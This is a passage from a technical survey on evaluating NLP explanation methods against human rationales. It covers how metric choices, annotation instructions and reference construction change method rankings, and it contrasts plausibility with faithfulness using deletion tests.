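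Ties like this are common, because any one word from a two-word phrase has an IoU of 0.5 with that phrase. Researchers also use the name IoU F1 for quite different calculations. Jakobsen and colleagues compare all the marked words in a text at once and report the share of texts whose IoU is at least 0.5. In their appendix, Muscato and colleagues give the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), also for all the marked words at once. The table shows the result of each version for the same marks.

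| Version of IoU F1 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Spans match if their IoU is more than 0.5 (DeYoung and colleagues) | 0 | 0.40 |
| The same, but an IoU of exactly 0.5 also counts | 0 | 0.80 |
| A text counts if its overall IoU is at least 0.5 (Jakobsen and colleagues) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) (formula in Muscato and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The last version equals token F1. Substituting IoU = |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*S* ∪ *R*| gives 2|*S* ∩ *R*| / (|*S* ∪ *R*| + |*S* ∩ *R*|), and the denominator equals |*S*| + |*R*|. Yet Muscato and colleagues report quite different values for IoU F1 and token F1, and their main text mentions a threshold, so they must have calculated IoU F1 differently. Readers can't compare IoU F1 scores between papers without checking the code.

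A threshold can also turn a small difference between methods into a large one. For a whole text, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67. In Jakobsen and colleagues' version, a method with a token F1 of 0.65 on every text scores zero, while one with 0.67 or slightly more on every text gets the maximum score.

### Scoring the whole ranking

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing k. It uses every possible cut-off, from the top word alone to the whole text, and plots precision against recall. A common way to calculate the area is average precision:

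AP = (1 / |*R*|) Σ precision at the rank of *w*, summed over every word *w* in *R*

A method's average precision is 1 if it ranks every word in the reference above every other word. Suppose P ranks *movie* fifth and *acting* sixth, and Q ranks *dreadful* fifth. Against the majority reference, P ranks the four marked words 1, 2, 5 and 6. Its precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 3/5 and 4/6, which averages 0.82. Q ranks the same words 1, 2, 3 and 5 and scores 0.95. Against the intersection, P scores 1.00 and Q scores 0.70.

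AUPRC removes the effect of k but not of the reference, so the ranking of the two methods still reverses when the reference changes. It also needs a yes-or-no label for every word in the reference, which makes it awkward to use with averaged annotations. Muscato and colleagues say they treat the average as a continuous measure of relevance, but they don't explain how they calculate precision from it.

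### Hard, union and soft rationales in hate speech detection

Muscato and colleagues studied how the method of combining rationales affects hate speech classifiers and their explanations. They used BERT-size models on two datasets, HateXplain in English and HateBRXplain in Portuguese, and took the models' attention weights as the explanation.

The researchers compared two ways of training on rationales. MRP (masked rationale prediction) first trains a model to predict hidden parts of the rationales, then trains it to classify posts. SRA (supervised rational attention) trains a model to classify posts and match its attention to the rationales at the same time. For each method, they varied the rationales used in training. "Hard" rationales come from a majority vote, "union" rationales include every word that anyone marked, and "soft" rationales give each word a continuous score. For SRA, they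 also tried randomly sampled words.

The table gives the scores for agreement with human rationales. The soft rows show the version with the highest token F1.

| Training | HateXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, hard | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
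| MRP, soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| SRA, hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

The most striking change is for MRP on HateXplain, where IoU F1 rises from 0.141 to 0.495 with union rationales but AUPRC falls from 0.745 to 0.239. If a researcher reports only one of these metrics, the choice determines whether union rationales appear to improve the explanations or make them worse.

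This can't be attributed to the choice of reference rationale, because each row is a separately trained model, so the model's attention changed along with the rationales. The soft versions were also trained on soft labels, which record how annotators divided between the categories. Isolating the effect of the reference would have required scoring the same word scores from one trained model against hard, union and soft rationales in turn. Other explanation methods might also give different results, since SRA's training targeted attention.

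The pattern doesn't hold elsewhere in the table either. On HateBRXplain, union rationales lowered all three scores for both kinds of training. With SRA on HateXplain, they lowered IoU F1 but slightly raised AUPRC, the opposite of what happened with MRP. The researchers used one random seed, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if they trained the same model again.

An AUPRC of 0.239 is suspicious. Annotators marked about 23 per cent of the tokens in HateXplain, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.23. But the same model has a token F1 of 0.534, well above the roughly 0.38 that selecting every word in a post of average length would give. It is hard to see how scores that rank words no better than chance could produce such a good selection. The two measures may have used different reference annotations or different attention values, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

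The SRA model trained on randomly sampled words has the highest IoU F1 of any model on HateXplain, at 0.557. The result would be less strange if the words were sampled only from those that someone had marked, but the researchers don't say whether they did this or sampled from the whole post. On HateBRXplain, the same training scored 0.373, far below the 0.716 for training on hard rationales. Until someone repeats the experiment, small differences in IoU F1 on HateXplain are poor evidence that a model has learned what people consider important.

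Muscato and colleagues also checked whether the scores were correlated across their models. On HateXplain, the correlation between IoU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, and between token F1 and AUPRC it was 0.50. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.65. These figures come from only about ten models per dataset, but they give little reason to expect that the same model will score best on different measures of plausibility.

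### Comparing with random scores

A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless we know what a method with no information would score. DeYoung and colleagues gave words random importance scores ten times and reported the average AUPRC alongside those of three explanation methods. The film reviews were among the datasets where all three methods beat the random scores. The table shows the other six datasets.

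| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |

On BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E, random scores beat two of the three methods, though on BoolQ the differences are tiny. An AUPRC of about 0.5 is far better than chance on Evidence Inference but worse than chance on CoS-E.

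One way to compare scores across datasets is to calculate (score − random) / (1 − random), which gives 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Attention then scores 0.50 on Evidence Inference and only 0.03 on CoS-E, although its raw score is higher on CoS-E.

The AUPRC of random scores should be close to the share of words that annotators marked, and somewhat higher in short texts. This fits Evidence Inference, where annotators marked 1.3 per cent of the tokens, but it doesn't obviously explain the random AUPRC of 0.594 on CoS-E, where they marked 26.6 per cent. Researchers should therefore measure the random baseline with the same texts and code as the methods, rather than estimate it from the average rationale length.

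### Comparing with human scores

A method can't reasonably be expected to score 1.0 if people don't. DeYoung and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing individual annotators with the majority, or members of their own team with the existing rationales. The average token F1 was 0.87 on FEVER and 0.65 on CoS-E. A BERT model they trained to extract rationales scored 0.81 on FEVER and 0.52 on CoS-E. Some of the model's difference in scores probably reflects how hard the CoS-E rationales are for anyone to reproduce, although the human figure for FEVER comes from only 24 documents.

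These ceilings can be too high when the annotator being scored helped to create the reference. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with the majority and found a recall of 0.989, a precision of 0.693 and an F1 of 0.799. A recall this close to 1 suggests that "majority" meant the words both annotators had marked, since neither could miss a word in that set. In that case, the F1 between the two annotators would be at most about 0.69.

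In the example, Anna, Ben and Carla also score higher against their own majority vote (0.80 on average) than against one another (0.61). Method Q scores 0.75 against the majority vote, which is below human level if the 0.80 average is the standard, but above it if the 0.61 average is.

Jakobsen and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured agreement between demographic groups. For each text, they compared a group's rationale with one drawn at random from the other five groups, and repeated the draw 20 times, so annotators were never compared with a reference that included their own marks.

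A model's score can exceed the agreement between individual annotators. The average IoU of 0.35 between annotators, presumably in HateXplain, corresponds to a token F1 of roughly 0.52, but the best SRA model that Muscato and colleagues trained scored 0.68 on that dataset. A majority vote removes some individual quirks, so a model that has learned the common pattern can match the vote more closely than one annotator matches another. The higher score doesn't mean the model is better than people at identifying hate speech.

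A fair comparison between a method and a human annotator would omit one annotator at a time, combine the others' marks, and score both the method and the omitted annotator against that reference. With only two or three annotators per text, the reference would be noisy, but equally noisy for both.

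## When a change of instructions changes the ranking of methods

Researchers can score an explanation method at several cut-offs, or against several combinations of the same annotations. They can rarely compare scores across different annotation instructions, because a published dataset usually contains annotations collected under only one set of instructions. Chiang and Lee had annotations of the same SST-2 sentences collected under seven sets of instructions, so they could check whether the instructions affect which method scores best.

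### Five methods against seven sets of annotations

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, where it classified 91.2 per cent of the development data correctly. They then used the five attribution methods to score the words of the 100 annotated sentences. For each sentence and instruction, they set k to the average length of the three annotations and took a method's highest kappa with any one annotator as its score.

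The table gives the averages over the 100 sentences. It lists the instructions by the length of the annotations they produced, shortest first.

| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient | Smooth Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 21% | 0.42 | 0.42 | **0.47** | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Word, critical | 29% | 0.42 | **0.43** | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
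| Part, support | 32% | 0.39 | 0.40 | **0.42** | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Word, support | 36% | **0.42** | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Short examples | 36% | **0.42** | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Part, critical | 38% | **0.42** | **0.42** | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Long examples | 45% | **0.41** | **0.41** | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first with the removal test and with "part, support", and third with the other five instructions. Its score ranges from 0.34 to 0.47, whereas the scores of Gradient and Smooth Gradient each vary by no more than 0.03. All three gradient methods score at least 0.04 higher than Occlusion and LIME under every instruction.

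Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Here *n* is the number of methods, *C* is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Five methods make ten pairs. "Word, support" and "part, support" agree on seven and disagree on three, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10, or 0.4. The three disagreements are all among the gradient methods, whose order is reversed.

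A tau of 0.4 is low, but it is hard to interpret with only five methods, because two unrelated rankings would reach 0.4 or more about 24 per cent of the time. Tau also ignores the size of the differences between methods. The version of tau that allows for ties is 0.53 between "word, support" and the removal test, which suggests a smaller change. Yet Integrated Gradients leads the next-best method by 0.05 in the removal test and by only 0.02 under "part, support".

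### Which reversals look real

Chiang and Lee give no confidence intervals, and many of the gaps are small, between 0.01 and 0.03. If a method and an annotator each mark six words in a 20-word sentence, one more word in common raises their kappa by 0.24. A gap of 0.01 over 100 sentences is therefore equivalent to one extra matching word in about four of them, and a gap of 0.03 to one in about 13. Gradient and Smooth Gradient are never more than 0.02 apart, and Occlusion and LIME are never more than 0.03 apart, so the changes in order within each pair probably mean nothing.

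The four vague instructions give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Rewording a vague request seems to make little difference to what people mark, so these four sets of annotations are close to repeats of one experiment. The gap between Integrated Gradients and Gradient still varies a lot. Integrated Gradients is 0.07 behind with "part, critical", 0.03 behind with "word, support", 0.02 behind with "word, critical" and 0.03 ahead with "part, support". The complete reversal among the gradient methods could therefore easily come from chance differences between sets of annotations rather than from the change from "word" to "part".

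The removal test is the best candidate for a real effect, because Integrated Gradients leads Gradient by 0.05 with it but trails by 0.07 with the long examples. However, the 0.05 lead is only slightly outside the range for the four vague instructions. This change is also the largest of many, and singling out the largest tends to exaggerate its size.

A stronger reason to take the change seriously is that Integrated Gradients scored lower the more words annotators marked. Across the seven instructions, the correlation between the share of words marked and the score is −0.94, and it is still −0.86 without the removal test. The correlation is −0.89 for LIME and −0.85 for Occlusion, but only −0.37 for Smooth Gradient and −0.11 for Gradient. Seven instructions are not many, but chance differences between groups of annotators would not usually produce such strong correlations.

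The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Longer annotations contain different words, including more function words, which Integrated Gradients may be worse at finding. They also raise k, which would hurt Integrated Gradients if it ranks only the strongest sentiment words well. Chiang and Lee changed the reference and k together, so their scores can't separate these effects. Kamp and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients needed a larger k to match people on e-SNLI, so doing better with short selections is not a general property of the method.

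Occlusion and the removal test both judge a word by what changes without it, but this similarity seems to make little difference to Occlusion's score. Chiang and Lee stress the similarity and note that Occlusion gets its best score, 0.34, with the removal test, as they would expect. However, it gets the same score with "part, support". Switching from "word, support" to the removal test raises Occlusion's score by only 0.02, while the score for Integrated Gradients, which removes nothing, rises by 0.08.

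### The same comparison on common-sense questions

Chiang and Lee repeated the comparison on 100 CoS-E questions, and the pattern did not hold. The table shows the range of each method's scores across the seven instructions, including the CoS-E results from their appendix.

| Method | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39–0.42 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.40–0.43 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34–0.47 | 0.29–0.36 |
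| Occlusion | 0.26–0.34 | 0.29–0.32 |
| LIME | 0.27–0.33 | 0.18–0.25 |

On CoS-E, Gradient and Smooth Gradient lead every other method by at least 0.25 with every instruction, and LIME always comes last. The order changes only between Gradient and Smooth Gradient, which are at most 0.02 apart, and between Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. Occlusion ties with Integrated Gradients once and leads it by 0.01 with both sets of examples. A researcher would therefore choose Gradient or Smooth Gradient whichever instruction she used.

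The relationship with length also does not hold on CoS-E, where Integrated Gradients scores highest with the longest annotations. The correlation between length and score is 0.49, compared with −0.94 on SST-2. If shorter annotations favour Integrated Gradients, they do so only on some tasks or with some models.

Chiang and Lee suggest that the cause is the weak CoS-E model, which answered only 48.5 per cent of the development questions correctly. They always explained the score of the correct answer, so for many questions the methods may have been explaining an answer that the model did not choose, which makes the CoS-E results hard to interpret. But a weak model does not obviously explain why Gradient matches people much better on CoS-E than on SST-2, where the model was far more accurate. This may be partly because annotators agreed more on CoS-E, which gives methods a more consistent target.

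The difference between the datasets is much larger than any effect of the instructions. With the removal test, Integrated Gradients is 0.05 ahead of Gradient on SST-2 and 0.31 behind on CoS-E. A researcher who wants a general ranking of methods should consider the choice of task at least as carefully as the instructions.

### How to check the SST-2 result

Researchers who have the individual annotations could test the result without collecting more. For two instructions, such as the removal test and the long examples, each sentence has six annotations. The researchers would randomly split these into two groups of three, recalculate k and the scores for each group, and record how much the gap between Integrated Gradients and Gradient differs between the groups. After repeating this 1,000 times, they would know how often a difference of 0.12 arises by chance. If one worker annotated many sentences,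 they should keep that worker's annotations together, because a personal habit affects all of them.

This would show whether the methods rank differently against the annotations from the two instructions, but not whether k is responsible. To test that, the researchers would score every method against all seven sets of annotations at several fixed values of k. If Integrated Gradients leads at k = 3 and trails at k = 8 whichever annotations they use, the cut-off explains the reversal. If at every k it leads only against the removal-test annotations, the reversal comes from which words the annotators marked.

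Researchers would also need to train the model several times. Chiang and Lee used one random seed, and a second BERT trained on the same data might rely on different words or give different attribution scores. Changes of instruction matter less if retraining the model changes the ranking just as often.

### Random errors mostly preserve the order

Better annotations don't necessarily change a ranking, since random errors may affect all methods equally. Suppose every word has a correct mark, yes or no, and *a* is the share of words on which a method gives that mark. Annotators make mistakes, so each mark in the reference rationale flips with probability *e*, independently of the method. If the method was right about a word, it still matches the reference with probability 1 − *e*. If it was wrong, it now matches with probability *e*. The expected agreement is therefore

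*a*′ = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

As long as *e* is below one half, *a*′ rises with *a*, so the better method still has the higher expected score, but the gap between two methods is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If one method is right about 80 per cent of words and another about 76 per cent, an error rate of 10 per cent lowers their expected scores to 74.0 and 70.8 per cent, and an error rate of 30 per cent lowers them to 62.0 and 60.4 per cent.

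Annotators probably miss evidence more often than they mark irrelevant words. This doesn't change the ranking of methods if they all keep the same number of words, as in top-k selection. Suppose annotators miss a share *m* of the correct words and wrongly mark a share *f* of the others. A method that replaces an incorrect word with a correct one raises its expected number of matches by 1 − *m* − *f*, which is positive as long as the annotators do better than chance.

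These results concern expected scores, and a real experiment can still rank the methods wrongly. Suppose two methods disagree on 20 per cent of the words, and the better one is ahead by one percentage point. With 100 sentences of 18 words each, treating the words as independent, the worse method would score higher about 17 per cent of the time even with perfect annotations, and about 35 per cent of the time with an annotation error rate of 30 per cent. More texts reduce the risk, but at that error rate a researcher needs about six times as many for the same confidence as with perfect annotations.

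Random errors can also reverse the expected ranking if some texts have more errors than others. Suppose method A agrees with the correct marks on 80 per cent of the words in easy texts and 90 per cent in hard ones, while method B agrees on 84 and 80 per cent. With equal numbers of easy and hard texts, A leads by 85 to 82 per cent. If annotators make no errors on the easy texts but flip 40 per cent of the marks on the hard ones, agreement on the hard texts falls to 58 per cent for A and 56 per cent for B. B now leads by 70 to 69 per cent overall, because the errors have cut A's lead on the hard texts from 10 points to 2. An error rate of 40 per cent is extreme, but texts do vary in this way. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, agreement between people was several times higher on one short review than on one long one.

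The guarantee doesn't fully cover Chiang and Lee's score either, because they keep only the best of three kappas, one for each annotator. Random errors raise some kappas and lower others, so a method that closely matches all three annotators has three chances of a high score. It therefore benefits more from keeping the best kappa than a method that matches one annotator slightly better but not the others.

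### Systematic shifts can reverse it

Instructions and interfaces lead annotators to mark or leave out particular kinds of words, rather than changing their marks at random. Explanation methods may differ in how often they pick those words.

Suppose methods A and B each select five words in each of 100 sentences. Annotators first mark only the strongest sentiment words, and A selects 200 of these while B selects 160. Under new instructions, the annotators also mark the rest of each phrase. A selects 100 of the added words and B selects 180. B now leads by 340 to 300, although neither method has changed and no annotator has made a mistake.

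In general, if *R* is the old reference rationale and *D* is the set of words that the new instructions add, B overtakes A when

|*B* ∩ *D*| − |*A* ∩ *D*| > |*A* ∩ *R*| − |*B* ∩ *R*|

In the example, B's advantage on the added words is 80, and A's advantage on the old words is 40. If the instructions remove words instead, A loses its lead when its advantage on the removed words is larger than its overall lead.

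Adding annotators doesn't solve this problem, because averaging keeps whatever they have in common, including the effect of their shared instructions. A larger group only makes the ranking under those instructions more certain, so the ranking can still reverse under different instructions even when agreement is high.

A single annotator's habits can have the same effect. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) calls annotators who tend to mark more words together "lumpers" and warns that this tendency is likely to affect rationales when each text has only one annotator. It also found that including words that only some annotators had marked helped in hate speech detection, so at least some of the words that lumpers add are useful evidence rather than errors.

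*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which tests a method for explaining text-generating models, argues that any noise left in its reference rationales is unlikely to affect the ranking of methods. The rationales consist of words that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, both marked, and the two models disagree on only about 8 per cent of the candidate words.

That is reasonable for random errors, which would change the ranking only if they were frequent or the methods' scores were very close. But agreement between the models can't rule out a systematic preference that they share. If both leave out function words, or both mark single words where people would mark phrases, their agreement will be high and the reference will still favour some methods. Keeping only the words that both marked also shortens the reference, which is another systematic shift. An easy check would be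 to score the methods against the words that either model marked.

### When to expect a reversal

A change of instructions is most likely to change which method comes first under these conditions:

- The leading methods have similar scores. On SST-2, the three gradient methods are within 0.03 of one another with the "word, support" instruction, so a small shift can change their order. On CoS-E, the two leaders are so far ahead that no instruction threatens them.
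- The new instructions add or remove a particular kind of word, and the methods differ in how often they select it. Replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" probably doesn't do this, but a removal test does.
- The researcher sets k from the length of the annotations, and some methods rank their first few words much better than the rest.
- The comparison uses few texts or annotators. The ranking may then change even if the instructions have no effect.

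Annotations and methods can differ in form, for example in whether they treat a phrase as a unit or as separate words. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared explanations that score single tokens with explanations that score interactions between tokens or between longer spans. Both kinds of interaction explanation agreed with human annotations better than the single-token explanations, which often scored below a random baseline. An interface that encourages people to mark whole phrases would probably increase the advantage of span explanations, while one that makes them click each word might reduce it. The study did not vary the annotation protocol, so these effects are predictions.

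Stop words could have a similar effect. Brandl and Eberle compared the most influential tokens from human rationales with those from attribution methods on news articles about forced labour. Stop words made up roughly 34 to 39 per cent of the human tokens but 12 to 25 per cent of the attribution tokens. Discouraging people from marking stop words should bring their rationales closer to the methods' choices, and the methods that select the fewest stop words should benefit most. Chiang and Lee don't report how many stop words each method selected, so we can't tell whether this explains the strong result for Integrated Gradients.

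### Other comparisons that change the reference

Very different references can still give similar rankings. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) ranked five explanation methods against two human signals. One was annotators' marking of the answer to a question about a short text. The other was how long people looked at each word while searching for the answer, as recorded by webcam. The methods were first-layer attention, last-layer attention, Attention Rollout, LRP and gradient times input.

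The researchers used four multilingual models related to BERT, each in English, Spanish and German. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and language, the rankings from gaze correlated significantly with those from marked answers, with Spearman correlations (another measure of similarity between rankings) from 0.52 to 0.97. A correlation of 0.52 would not be significant with only five ranks, so the calculation must use more values, perhaps separate results from the three training runs of each model. If so, the values aren't independent and the significance is overstated.

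This similarity is striking because gaze identified the answers only modestly well. Given a random word from the answer and another from elsewhere in the text, people had looked longer at the answer word about 59 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the language, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Much of the difference between the two signals probably comes from inaccurate webcam tracking, which is unlikely to favour any explanation method. According to the derivation above, such errors should shrink the gaps between methods but mostly preserve their order.

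The rankings also differed systematically, with first-layer attention tending to rank higher against gaze than against marked answers. Brandl and colleagues note that earlier studies also found a close match between gaze and the first layers of language models. The marked answers favoured the gradient-based methods in most models. Switching from one signal to the other could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about first-layer attention, even though the rankings are similar overall.

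The scoring may have helped keep the rankings stable. Brandl and colleagues compared the whole ranking of words with the human signal, so they did not need to choose k, whereas in Chiang and Lee's experiment k changed with every set of annotations. The gaze study also used questions whose answers average only two or three words, which leaves much less room for disagreement about the evidence than a film review does.

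When Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales from different demographic groups, they kept the explanation methods fixed and did not report any change in which method scored best. One of their 16 models, DistilRoBERTa, matched the human rationales best on both sentiment datasets, whichever group had supplied them. Its average token F1 over all three datasets was 0.36, compared with 0.29 across all the models. This ranking is of models rather than methods, but it fits the same rule, since a lead that large is hard to reverse by changing the annotators.

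### Current language models

Nobody appears to have repeated Chiang and Lee's comparison on current language models. Their 2022 experiment used BERT-base, and the gaze study also used BERT-type models. Muscato and colleagues still chose BERT-type models in 2026 to compare their results with earlier work, and they changed how the models were trained rather than the instructions.

Brandl and Eberle did the closest work on newer models, studying Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral. But their two sets of SST-2 rationales cover different sentences, and they did not rank attribution methods by agreement with people. Mihaila ranked many attribution methods on SST-2, but under only one annotation procedure. Mihaila's reference rationales averaged about three words, roughly half as many as Chiang and Lee's workers marked when given a vague request, so the two studies' rankings may differ for that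 reason alone.

The BERT results may not apply to newer models, partly because attribution methods produce different kinds of output on them. Brandl and Eberle found that the highest-scoring tokens often included the marker that opens the text and other parts of the prompt. On the forced-labour articles, formatting tokens made up between 6 and 33 per cent of the top attribution tokens, depending on the model, but only 2 or 3 per cent of the tokens people marked. Under top-k selection, formatting can therefore displace words that an annotator could have marked. Researchers would have to decide whether to exclude such tokens before ranking the methods, and that decision could change the ranking.

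The experiment is cheap enough to repeat. At eight cents per annotation, Chiang and Lee's 100 sentences, with three annotators for each of seven instructions, cost $168, before the website's fees and the cost of selecting the workers. Using six annotators per instruction would raise this to $336 and let researchers split each group in two to measure directly how much the ranking changes when the instructions stay the same.

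## Whether agreement with people shows how a model decided

If a method comes first whichever instructions the annotators followed, a researcher knows that it picks the words people pick. To conclude that it also explains the model best, she needs an argument like this:

1. People mark the words that are evidence for the correct label.
2. The method picks mostly the same words.
3. The model is accurate, so it relies on the evidence people use.
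4. The method therefore picks the words the model relies on.

Comparing a method with annotators never tests the third step, so that step is a hidden premise. An accurate model must have found something that predicts the label, but people might not call it evidence. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite two studies of BERT classifiers trained on film reviews. When a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignored the rest of the text.

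### When a model relies on the wrong word

A model might be trained on reviews in which nearly every text containing *sequel* was negative. It might then correctly label "This sequel is dull, with flat jokes and clumsy direction" as negative mainly because of *sequel*, with *dull* and *jokes* contributing a little. Annotators would mark *dull*, *flat* and *clumsy* as their rationale.

A faithful method picks *sequel*, *dull* and *jokes*. Only *dull* is in the reference rationale, so the method's token F1 is 0.33. An unfaithful method that picks *dull*, *flat* and *clumsy* scores 1. A fixed list of negative adjectives would also score 1, even if nobody had run the model. A researcher who ranks methods by agreement with people would therefore choose an unfaithful one and miss the model's fault.

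Agreement depends on both the model and the method:

| | Method describes the model correctly | Method describes the model wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the evidence people use | High agreement | Usually low agreement |
| Model relies on something else | Low agreement | High or low agreement |

Dembinsky and colleagues make a similar point about visual explanations. A person who sees an unexpected explanation can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

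A simple inequality shows how close to true the premise has to be. Let *H* be the words people mark and *W* the words the model relies on, and let *d* count the words that are in one set but not the other. For two methods, A and B,

*d*(A, *W*) ≤ *d*(A, *H*) + *d*(*H*, *W*)

*d*(B, *W*) ≥ *d*(B, *H*) − *d*(*H*, *W*)

A is therefore certain to be closer to the model than B if

*d*(B, *H*) − *d*(A, *H*) > 2*d*(*H*, *W*)

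A's lead over B in matching people must be more than twice the distance between people and the model. Suppose all the sets are the same size and A matches one more word than B in every five sentences. With six-word rationales in 20-word sentences, that lead is about 0.05 in kappa. Each extra match reduces A's distance from people by 2, so A's average lead is 0.4 and the average distance between people and the model must be below 0.2. If the model's words never differ from people's by more than one swapped word, they must differ in fewer than one sentence in ten.

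This is the worst case, since a mismatch between people and the model may lower both methods' scores equally. The calculation also simplifies by assuming that a model relies on a definite set of words. But leads of 0.05 or less are common in published comparisons, and few researchers could show that their model matches people that closely.

### Why annotators can't check faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should keep human judgements of explanations out of tests of faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can't tell whether the explanation is faithful by reading it. Asking them whether it looks right therefore measures its plausibility.

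They also object to using correct labels in these tests, because a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Comparisons with human rationales rarely meet this standard. Chiang and Lee always explained the score of the correct answer, and Mihaila left out texts the model had misclassified, which would most interest a developer looking for faults.

Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They think this may be the worst case. An obviously strange explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

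The argument that people can't supply the right answer is a little too strong. It applies to annotators who have never seen the model, but a researcher who controls the training data can make a model rely on a word she has chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg also oppose treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will nearly always fail on some text. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of text.

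### Deleting words, or keeping only those words

The deletion tests that DeYoung and colleagues included in ERASER need neither annotators nor correct labels. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its own predicted label for text *x*, and let *r* be the words a method selects. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

A method does well if comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model loses confidence without the selected words, and sufficiency is low, meaning those words alone are enough for the same answer. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results.

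In the *sequel* example, suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full sentence. All the probabilities behind this table are invented.

| Words selected | Token F1 with annotators | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sequel*, *dull*, *jokes* | 0.33 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| *dull*, *flat*, *clumsy* | 1.00 | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 |

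Both deletion tests identify the faithful method here. Their main weakness is that a sentence with words missing is unlike the texts the model learned from. The model's predicted probability may fall because the sentence is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant.

### How human rationales score on these tests

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied the deletion tests to human rationales instead of to an explanation method's output. This comes close to testing the unstated premise. If an accurate model relies on the evidence people use, its answer should stay the same when it is given only the marked words, and its confidence should fall when those words are removed.

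They trained four kinds of model on six datasets. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with about 117 million parameters. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that higher is better on both tests, and counted any rise in probability as no change:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*))

With RoBERTa, the human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.77 on e-SNLI, 0.85 on MultiRC, and close to 0.85 on SST, a dataset of film-review sentences. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 across the six datasets. RoBERTa therefore used the marked words, but they were not always enough for it to reach the same answer with the same confidence.

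Some low scores came from gaps in the rationales. One rationale for a claim about an album left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. Another marked one personal attack in a Wikipedia comment but missed a second. Its comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the remaining attack was enough for the model to make the same prediction. Other low scores came from flaws in the model. An annotator reasonably justified a contradiction label by marking *sits* in one sentence and *laying* in the other, but sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model had not learned that these words conflict.

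A high score can be misleading too. In WikiAttack, a collection of Wikipedia comments, annotators marked personal attacks, so they left harmless comments unmarked. One such empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when it sees no text at all. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the whole text changes the prediction:

null difference = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(empty text))

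corrected sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)) / null difference

corrected comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

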